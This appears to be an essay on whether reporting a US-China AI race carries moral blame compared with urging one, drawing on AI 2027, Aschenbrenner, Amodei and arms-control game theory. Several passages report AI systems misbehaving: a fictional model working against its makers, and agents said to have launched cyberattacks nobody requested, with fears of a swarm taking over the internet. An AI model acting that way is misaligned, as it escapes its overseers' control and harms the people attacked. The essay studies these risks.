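# Describing an AI race and promoting one: is there a moral difference?

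## The question and the terms it needs

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI, and journalists, officials and executives often describe the two countries as being in a race. Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026) that by mid-September 2026 the Trump administration had flatly refused calls from the AI industry to slow development, citing the race against China.

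AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a news report from the week before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, opens with "The race for AI supremacy is set to hang over next week's meeting" of the two presidents. Another sentence about this rivalry filled a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* in January 2025: "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, placed the advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, according to Transformer's history of the AI race idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

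The reporter states that a race exists, while Wang wants the president to win it. Most people will feel that if the race ends badly, Wang is responsible in a way the reporter is not, because Wang asked for it and the reporter only mentioned it. But readers of the news report also come to believe there is a race, and an official who believes that may want to win it without any urging from Wang. Does the reporter then share responsibility for what the official does?

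Wang's financial interest complicates the comparison a little, because it is easy to think worse of someone who has something to sell. His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Senator Chris Coons, who does not run an AI company, has made much the same appeal. The columnist Elgan (2026) quotes him in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact* as saying, "We cannot allow China to leap ahead of us." Any moral difference between urging a race and reporting one has to hold for Coons as well as for Wang.

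### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that. Neither term has a settled use. The congressional commission that called for an American AGI programme in 2024 defined AGI more strictly, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Trump administration now prefers "superintelligence", or "SI", as its term for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Given the administration's broad use of the term, the name is not evidence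 that either government was trying to build superintelligence in the strict sense.

A *race claim* is the statement that the United States and China are each trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the other. Because the claim is about aims, a country that builds AI quickly but does not much care who reaches AGI first is not racing in this sense, though an observer could not tell this from model scores alone.

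*Describing* an AI race means saying that a race exists or predicting that one will, without recommending that anyone take part. *Promoting* one means urging a country to enter, speed up or win the race, either openly or through the way one presents the facts. People often urge others to act without telling them to. For example, a parent who tells a dawdling child that the bus leaves in two minutes is stating a fact in order to make the child hurry.

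Responsibility also has two senses, and people arguing about race talk switch between them. A person is *causally* responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, and *morally* responsible, in the sense used here, if they deserve blame for contributing. A postman who unknowingly delivers a blackmail letter contributes to the blackmail but deserves no blame. It is harder to say whether he deserves blame if he has read the letter. Proof that journalists helped bring about a race would show that they were causally responsible, but it would take a further argument to show that they were morally responsible.

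### Four kinds of statement

People who talk about the race report, forecast, warn and exhort, and often do several of these in one breath.

A report states what is now the case. The AsiaOne sentence is a report, and so is the opening of *AI arms race takes centre stage* (2026), where Ghobrial writes that "no amount of diplomatic pageantry could hide the fact" that the two countries are in an arms race. Ghobrial recommends nothing there, but he chooses a military word and treats as settled a claim that several writers dispute.

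A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or probably will. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told CNBC in August 2026 that he "wouldn't be surprised" if Chinese developers began to dominate the frontier (the most advanced models) by the end of that year or the next. AsiaOne reported the remark as evidence about who is ahead, and most readers would take it that way.

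A warning is a forecast of harm, made so that somebody will prevent it, and in this debate warnings are used to argue both for and against racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). Elgan thinks Coons and Bessent are wrong, and he warns against racing and wants treaties in place of "an all-out arms race". Listeners can infer the advice in either warning without hearing the word "should", and Bessent's advice is to win. His warning is therefore promotion under the definition above, although it is phrased as a prediction. Elgan's warning is not promotion, but he has to quote the politicians to answer them, which passes their lines on to new readers.

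Exhortations tell somebody to run or to win. Wang's advertisement is as pure a specimen as one could ask for.

Statements that both describe an AI race and promote it are more common than statements that do only one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration believed an AI race was under way and that "we want the United States to win", as reported in AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025). The first half is a report and the second is a wish that, coming from an official, works as an exhortation. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Sacks was presenting, combines the two at greater length. The text excerpted by the think tank CNAS (2025) begins with a report that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance", and two sentences later it adds the exhortation that "it is imperative that the United States and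 its allies win this race." The distinction between describing and promoting therefore has to be applied to individual sentences rather than to whole documents or people, and some sentences will be hard to classify.

### Three races under one name

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "race" itself, which people use for at least three contests.

One AI race is between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete for customers, staff and the best model, and they would do so even if China had no AI industry. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Their proposal concerned the race between companies. When a reporter asked Trump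 whether the industry should slow down, he talked about a different race, citing the American lead over China.

Another race is between states, for the economic and military use of AI. Sacks meant this race when he said, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". It covers exports, technical standards, factories and weapons. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, an increase that makes sense even to someone who doesn't believe in AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for national AI strategy, is also part of this race. It concerns the spread of AI applications through industry and, according to Transformer, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.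 Countries can be ahead or behind in this kind of race, but it has no set end, and both can come out of it richer.

The race between states for AGI is the only one of the three that would make the race claim true. Its supposed prize is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The tone is desperate because second place is worth very little if whoever arrives first dominates permanently. Transformer reports that this idea became popular in American policy circles under President Biden, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly.

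Arguments about one race regularly use evidence about another. Sacks said in 2025 that China was probably three to six months behind, and in 2026 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Those figures, which AsiaOne collects under the heading of a "development race", measure the distance between products. They are relevant to who would win a race for AGI, but they provide little evidence about whether Beijing has entered one, since a company can close a gap in chatbots while its government thinks mostly about factories. Even the people who promote the race disagree about its purpose. They speak of research breakthroughs, of setting the technology's standards and of breaking the AGI barrier, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* concludes from this mixture that the contest has "no clear prize or finish line". That seems right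 as a description of how people talk about the race, but it doesn't show that no government is aiming at AGI.

### Public statements, 2017 to 2026

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, in Transformer's account. The main public statements since then are these:

- **2017:** China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS told American readers, in a sponsored *Atlantic* article, that the contest was at least as consequential as the space race.
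- **2021:** The National Security Commission on AI, a US federal body under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans".
- **2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay "Situational Awareness" that the survival of the free world was at stake and that America must out-build China.
- **19 November 2024:** The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top item among its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported.
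- **23 July 2025:** The White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", the full title given by Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, and Trump declared the same day that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.
- **Early September 2026:** Bessent told a Breitbart News event that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".
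- **13 September 2026:** Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it so "because whoever wins AI wins".

Nearly all of these speakers are American, and nearly all are promoting a race. The Chinese entry announces a bid to lead in AI, not to reach AGI first. The chronology includes few people who describe a race, because a phrase in common use has no particular date to record. These were the reporters, analysts and forecasters who mentioned "the AI race" in passing during the same nine years, until many influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley came to treat the race as "simply fact", in Transformer's phrase.

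The same officials were also negotiating. About a week after the Breitbart event, Bessent said the United States was open to talks with China on "shared risks". At the summit of 24 September, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two men still agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By November, ChinaTechNews reported, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A minister's statement about a race is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to what that minister's government will do next.

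### Three positions and the questions between them

Defenders of plain reporting believe that someone who accurately tells the public about a race bears no blame for it, whatever governments do with the news. Advocates of an American victory believe that the race is real and the stakes are enormous, so urging the United States on is a duty. Critics of the *race narrative*, the widely repeated account of AI as a contest between two countries with one winner, argue that describing the race helps to create it.

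Liu and Widder (2026) summarize the critics' view in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*: "The race is not a fact that the commentary describes." They argue that people use race claims to justify spending, export restrictions and new institutions, then cite all three as proof of the race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". According to the article, the fiction could become a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

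Four questions divide these camps.

1. Can a statement about a race be only a description? Sacks's remark splits neatly into a report and a wish. If the report alone already moves listeners towards the wish, the split matters less than it seems to.
2. What does accuracy excuse? A true race claim and a false one may have the same effect on a nervous official. It is natural to blame the author of the false one more, and much less obvious that truth clears an author completely.
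3. Does talk of a race change what states do? This is a question of fact, and a good deal hangs on it. If governments would have restricted the same chips and funded the same data centres without the talk, the describers have contributed nothing to the race and nobody can blame them for its consequences.
4. When does a foreseen effect bring blame? A journalist may know that some readers will take the word "race" as a reason to run, may wish that they would not, and may print it anyway because it is true. The journalist is then in the position of the postman who has read the letter, except that a journalist also chooses the words.

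## The case that reporting a race is blameless

A journalist who knows that some readers will take the word "race" as a reason to compete can still offer a substantial defence. This messenger's defence, which also covers truthful forecasters, rests on several arguments of very uneven quality. The best concerns the harm that silence can do. The most popular, that the rivalry already existed, is weaker than it looks.

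### *AI 2027*

Forecasts are the hardest test for the claim that reporting a race is blameless. *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Lifland, Larsen and two others, is a fictional month-by-month history of the near future, up to the arrival of superintelligence. They offered it as their best guess at what would happen.

The plot is a race from beginning to end. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up AI research, hoping to win "twin arms races" against its American competitors and against China. In mid-2026 China's leader gives in to hawks who say he can no longer ignore the race towards AGI, and starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The American president responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By the autumn OpenBrain's researchers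 have signs that their newest model is working against them, but the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and humanity dies, and one in which it slows down and people keep control.

The authors wrote that the AI 2027 scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They thought the "slowdown" choice was better than the "race" one, but did not endorse everything people do in either branch. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and added, "we emphatically are not doing this".

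SE Gyges, the critic in that debate, thinks their intentions made little difference. Gyges believes readers broadly took *AI 2027* as a cautionary tale about competition with China, though it was meant to be one about unsafe AI. The charge was still current in 2026. The show notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, listed *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" as scenarios that, according to a speaker, "hyperstition the race". To hyperstition something is to make a fiction come true by spreading it.

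Gyges's main evidence is an interview in which Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Gyges counts this as a complete failure, while another participant in the debate counts it as a triumph because Vance did not dismiss a pause outright.

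One interview can't settle this, because nobody recorded what Vance would have said before he read *AI 2027*. It is also unclear which message he should have taken from it. China does not stop in either ending, as one of the scenario's defenders pointed out. But in the August 2027 chapter, China has an interest in an arms control treaty, and its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere". Two months later, it joins other countries in demanding a pause. A reader could easily forget this diplomacy and remember only the stolen model.

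### The rivalry came first

Many defenders of race reporting argue that nobody deserves blame for an outcome they did nothing to bring about. American officials wanted to beat China at AI long before any particular article or scenario appeared, so, on this view, its author added nothing to the race and is not to blame for it.

The participant who was pleased with Vance's answer argued that the American policy community had been competing with China for over a decade, that its default response to any new technology was "we must beat China", and that *AI 2027* did not invent the AI race.

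All of that may be true, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because people can add to a rivalry they did not start. The same participant added that policymakers usually think of AI as a "normal technology", one to lead in as they would in drones, rather than as a race to AGI or superintelligence. If so, they already had a contest over chips and exports, and a vivid story about superintelligence showed them a prize that only one country could win. The story's authors seem to have believed that such descriptions can influence governments, since the Chinese leader in their plot commits himself after his advisers tell him about the race.

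The argument is a good defense of a reporter who writes that two countries are competing over chips, which both governments already know. It is a much weaker defense of a writer who tells them that the winner will dominate forever. Whether such claims have changed what governments do is a separate and difficult question.

### What the journalists' code requires

The public also has a claim to the facts. Citizens cannot influence a policy they have never heard of, and a race to superintelligence would be among the most important policies any government has adopted. Those whose work is to inform the public therefore ought to report it, and it would be odd to blame them for doing so.

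Journalists wrote this reasoning into their own rules. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) opens with the belief that "public enlightenment is the forerunner of justice and the foundation of democracy". *Professional Codes of Ethics* calls it the most influential code in American journalism. Its first principle, "Seek Truth and Report It", says reporters should hold the powerful to account and try to keep public business in the open. A reporter who discovered that two governments were secretly racing to build superintelligence, and withheld the story for fear of making things worse, would find that decision hard to justify.

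But under the second principle, "Minimize Harm", reporters should weigh the public's need for information against the harm that publishing may do, and should recognise that legal access to a fact is not an ethical justification for printing it. They should also consider the long-term effects of a story's reach and permanence. The Society of Professional Journalists adds that the code "should be read as a whole", so a reporter can't cite only the duty to seek truth.

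Much race coverage would have trouble meeting even the first principle. Under it, reporters should provide context and take special care not to oversimplify when they promote or summarise a story, as headlines do. An "AI race" headline over an article about chip exports is a fair example of oversimplifying. Reporters should also give the public as much information as possible for judging a source's motives. A story that quotes Alexandr Wang on the need to win but leaves out his company's Pentagon deal doesn't do this.

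The code undercuts the messenger's claim that accuracy is the whole job, but it doesn't support much more than that. Most of its specific advice on harm concerns people who appear in the news, such as children, victims of sex crimes and suspects awaiting trial. Nothing in it deals with a story that might make two governments more afraid of each other. The general instruction to balance need against harm is broad enough to cover such a story, but it includes no guidance on how to weigh the two. The code is also voluntary, and the society describes it as a guide, not a set of rules.

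The society encourages "all people in all media" to use its principles, so it is fair to hold forecasters to them too. *AI 2027* does well on labelling, since it tells readers plainly that it is a prediction and not advice. It does worse on context. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario to make it engaging, and Gyges complains that the resulting techno-thriller drowns out the part about safety.

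### Readers decide for themselves

An official who increases an arms budget in response to a news report could have decided otherwise. Competent adults are responsible for their own decisions, so on this view the official bears all the blame, and shifting any of it to the writer would be condescending to the official.

*AI 2027* treated its readers as people capable of disagreeing. It asked for rebuttals and announced plans to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Kokotajlo also said that he would rather have a broad public conversation than have a few powerful people use their influence in private.

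However, a writer can still be to blame even when an official is fully to blame. The writer may also have influenced the decision by determining which options the official could see. Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, pressed this point in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation about the scenario. She thought that the authors' credentials and smooth story made the future look practically inevitable, while their hope that none of it would happen was in a footnote. She asked why, if they wanted to prevent that future, they didn't show readers where people could still change course.

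According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the group did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. He added that policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. Huang suspected that Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and asked why the group had not waited to release the scenario until the recommendations were ready.

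Huang was right about the influence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal news site, in August 2026 that the scenario "went mega viral", and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts its readership in the millions. He believes it helped the public debate. It may have, but he can no longer excuse the next scenario by saying he has little influence. Huang's complaint about inevitability is less convincing. The story has two endings, which diverge when a committee votes on whether to slow down, so it hardly presents the future as fixed. Huang noticed the vote too, and found it bleak that a couple of people should decide the fate of the universe.

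Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its promised recommendations in July 2026, fifteen months after the forecast. The group calls the new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario includes a flowchart of an American president's choices, in which racing China through the final stage is "Plan D", the default. Nobody can now reasonably accuse the group of wanting a race. But for more than a year, the forecast's readers, including the vice president, had a description of the race without these recommendations.

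Kokotajlo may also have a regret about the new scenario, *AI 2040*. Nothing important happens in it until America and China reach a deal, and he now thinks serious American regulation should come earlier because it would make the deal easier to get. In his view, China hawks who want to wait for Beijing have the order backwards. The order of events in the story might well be enough to make a reader side with the hawks, which is close to what Huang was worried about.

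### Truth and concealment

If writers had to withhold true statements whenever publication might make a race worse, somebody would have to judge when that was the case. The people with the best information would be officials and company executives, who also have the most to hide. They could use the rule to conceal a failed safety test as easily as a military secret. Such a rule would be very useful to a company like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to outsiders.

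This argument against censorship is hard to answer, but it doesn't show that reporting is blameless, because a critic can oppose censorship and still think that a particular writer acted badly. A wedding guest who reads out the groom's old debts has told no lies and broken no law, but the other guests can reasonably think less of him for doing it.

Readers of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" had much the same argument on an internet forum. One complained that the essay seemed designed to make its own story come true, citing its suggestions that a small circle of the smartest people already believed all this and that the geopolitical outcome was inevitable. Another objected that nearly all of these were factual claims, that anyone who thought them wrong should say so and explain why, and that there was nothing improper about making them if they were true.

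The critic replied with an imaginary conversation in which someone asks an awkward question about a trading firm's finances. An insider answers that the team is made up of brilliant engineers and that anyone who joins will be a millionaire. Both claims may be true, but neither answers the question, and the insider makes them so that the questioner will feel foolish for asking.

This seems right, and it shows that a true statement can still be blameworthy. But it counts for less against people who only describe a race, because Aschenbrenner was urging America to win and the insider's answers are a kind of salesmanship. *AI 2027* comes closest to salesmanship in drawing attention to its authors' forecasting record, and Huang disliked that it did so. But a forecaster's record is evidence about a forecast, in a way that brilliant engineers are not evidence about a firm's accounts.

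### The costs of silence

Keeping quiet about a race also does harm, which people who urge writers to be careful tend to forget when they count the harm of publishing. The public cannot restrain a race it doesn't know about, and two governments cannot sign a treaty about a race that neither will admit to. If the race is dangerous, the people it hurts are also harmed by the silence.

*AI 2027* offers a good illustration, though not evidence, because it is fiction. For most of the story, OpenBrain hides its best models' abilities from the public. When it withholds a model called Agent-2 from release, only insiders, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know the full extent of the model's abilities. The secrecy keeps the facts from American voters and allies, but China already has them. Then a whistleblower leaks a memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign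 leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up a committee that might never have existed without the leak, and its vote decides how the story ends.

*AI 2040* applies the same idea to policy. It proposes a "verified slowdown" instead of companies "racing each other in secrecy", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo wants AI companies to disclose everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work.

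In *AI 2027*, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies also respond to the leak by insisting that an arms race is on and that America has to be first. But the leaked memo contained evidence that a particular AI was working against its makers, not news of a race. Hardly anyone outside the company knew this, and keeping such a fact quiet could be disastrous. Nobody would lose anything if reporters avoided the phrase "AI race", which every newspaper reader has met hundreds of times. The argument is therefore a strong defence of a reporter who reveals a secret programme, a theft or a failed safety test, but a very weak defence of one who merely calls the whole business a race.

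Sometimes it is hard to report the facts about AI competition without calling it a race. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* wrote that politicians see AI and China as separate issues and will connect them only if they first accept that there is a race to superintelligence. If that is right, anyone who wants a treaty to end the race must first convince leaders that it exists, knowing that some of them would prefer to win it.

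Kokotajlo told Axios that a good plan is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it. That is a fair answer if they ignore his description of the race as well as his advice. Leaders who believe the description but reject the advice are a greater danger, because they may race harder than if he had written nothing.

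## The case for openly urging the United States to win

Some writers openly argue that the United States ought to reach superintelligence before China does, and would be pleased to learn that a leader had read them and decided to race harder. They can't defend themselves by saying that they are only describing the race, so they need a good argument for racing. They argue that superintelligence will give whoever has it first a decisive advantage, and that China's authoritarian government might get it first. A comfortable lead for the democracies would prevent that and give them time to make the technology safe. Anyone who believes this will think it worse to keep quiet than to speak up.

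### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument at length in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He begins with military power. He thinks billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead can do is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks it would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

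He then has to show that China could win, although he acknowledged that Chinese companies were behind at the time. He thought their 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, were good enough. In a decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably outbuild America on data centres too. American labs guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal whatever else China lacked.

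Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognized the importance of AGI, and he advised Americans to assume that they would. So one of the best-known arguments for winning the race did not depend on China already being in it.

Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory because of what superintelligence could do for a dictator. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse orders or join a coup. Robots would do neither, and a regime that had them, along with near-perfect lie detection, might last forever. He admits that he doesn't know what the Communist Party intends and that it might behave responsibly, but he doesn't want to take the chance. He also avoids claiming that Americans have better values. He argues that nobody knows what the right values are, so it is safer to leave power where people can still correct their mistakes.

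The argument about safety starts from the main objection to racing, which is that haste makes AI dangerous. Aschenbrenner agrees, and concludes that the United States must get far enough ahead that it doesn't need to rush. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months checking that it could control its systems and still finish first, whereas a two-month lead would force it to go through the most dangerous period without stopping.

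He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful". Two governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one, he argues, would also realise that a few months could be decisive, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. He says nuclear arms control was easier in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. He would wait until an American victory was clear, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

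In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this prediction his main claim, but he also argues that the government should start early. He generally opposes heavy government involvement in technology, and he opposed it for AGI too until he joined an AI lab and decided that start-ups could not handle superintelligence.

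### Amodei's version, and how it changed

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a more hopeful spirit. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he offered an "entente strategy" as his "current guess" at the best approach. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than fighting. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", making permanent the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won.

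Amodei was blunter in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly good model. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he wrote that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Without the chips, China would have to live in a world with one AI power, at least for a while. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed the common objection to American AI laws that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and called it "absolutely correct".

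By January 2026, Amodei's list of dangers was longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse AI to seize power, and wrote of an "existential imperative" to stop it from taking the lead. But he put democracies second and also included AI companies, which he admitted was awkward for him to say as the head of one. He was also sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, except perhaps on biological weapons.

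In *2028* (2026), Anthropic wanted the democracies to lead in AI, and argued that they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. Like Aschenbrenner, it also warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before they had made them safe. However, Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and the company expected the contest to have no end.

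This is a bigger departure from Aschenbrenner than it may seem, because his case for urgency depends on the race having something like a finish line. In a contest that never ends, falling behind for a year is bad but recoverable, so the case for accepting great risks to avoid it is much weaker.

Amodei later changed his advice about speed. In July 2026 he was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who asked the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). That September he gave his own reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

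Two things had persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in an incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet. He didn't think he had been wrong to reject a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI.

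His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. In November he followed this with principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

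Between 2024 and 2026, Amodei went from advocating "scaling quickly" to advocating a slowdown, and from general scepticism about international cooperation to making it part of his plan. By September 2026 he was still urging America to stay ahead, and he said a coordinated slowdown could preserve its lead.

This may conflict with what he told ChinaTalk, since America can slow down and stay ahead only if China slows down too or cannot catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that China would slow down because its companies would have weaker American models to work from. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly by harvesting the abilities of American models. If that is right, slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones. The reasoning is plausible, but it fails if Chinese labs are better at original work than Anthropic thinks.

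### Does the argument defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They conclude that these assumptions, which make a race seem necessary, also make it extremely dangerous.

The most immediate danger is war. If American superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing data centres. A rival that didn't understand superintelligence might leave the project alone, but it wouldn't be racing either. Secrecy wouldn't protect the project, because it is far too big to hide. Rivals that expected to win might also hold back, but they would expect to win only if the race were close, which is what Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid. He partly concedes the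 danger, since he thinks the incentives to strike first would be tremendous and that there is a real chance of a world war.

Another problem is that a machine that could defeat a superpower's army could also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up. They argue that people are most likely to lose control during such fast growth.

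Aschenbrenner would answer that this is what the lead is for. But a lead makes nobody safer unless its holder uses it to work on safety, and the record so far is discouraging. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's. American companies did not use those months to slow down, and by Amodei's account progress then became drastically faster. Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown also treated the lead as a reason to keep going. A national lead also doesn't belong to any one company. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. This difficulty is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the government in charge.

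Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that America might lose, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees which. They are also less sure than Katzke and Futerman that superintelligence would be decisive. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. That doesn't reassure them much, because a government that wrongly fears a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that a race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide.

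Rendall and his co-authors also find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Anthropic says Beijing is highly motivated to become the leading AI power and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. Both can be true, since leading in AI and racing to superintelligence are different aims. But the case for America to race now, as opposed to guarding its secrets and chips, is much weaker if nobody is racing against it.

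### Trust and treaties

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that nobody race and will race only if it expects the other to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Whether a government should hold back depends heavily on how bad it thinks losing would be. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it scores mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both countries at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it lowers the last score to minus 30, because it thinks losing to a superintelligent dictatorship would be a catastrophe, it has to be about 94 per cent sure. Aschenbrenner could accept that this is a trust dilemma and still want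 to race, because he thinks that defeat would be terrible and cheating easy.

Inspections would help by making each government surer of the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is a key part of it because they assume the two sides don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify compliance, since a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was more believable in December 2024 than it is now. The companies that sell AI to the public also use their systems to help build the next ones, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary businesses from the inside. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do something close to this in America, but nobody knows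 whether Beijing would let them in.

This shows that Aschenbrenner was too quick to call a treaty fanciful, especially since his own plan also ends in an agreement with China, but it doesn't show that a treaty would work.

### What happens after a win

The writer Gwern Branwen has asked what is supposed to happen after a victory. Advocates of racing describe that in far less detail than the race itself. If China is a year behind when America gets superintelligence, China will have it a year later unless somebody prevents it.

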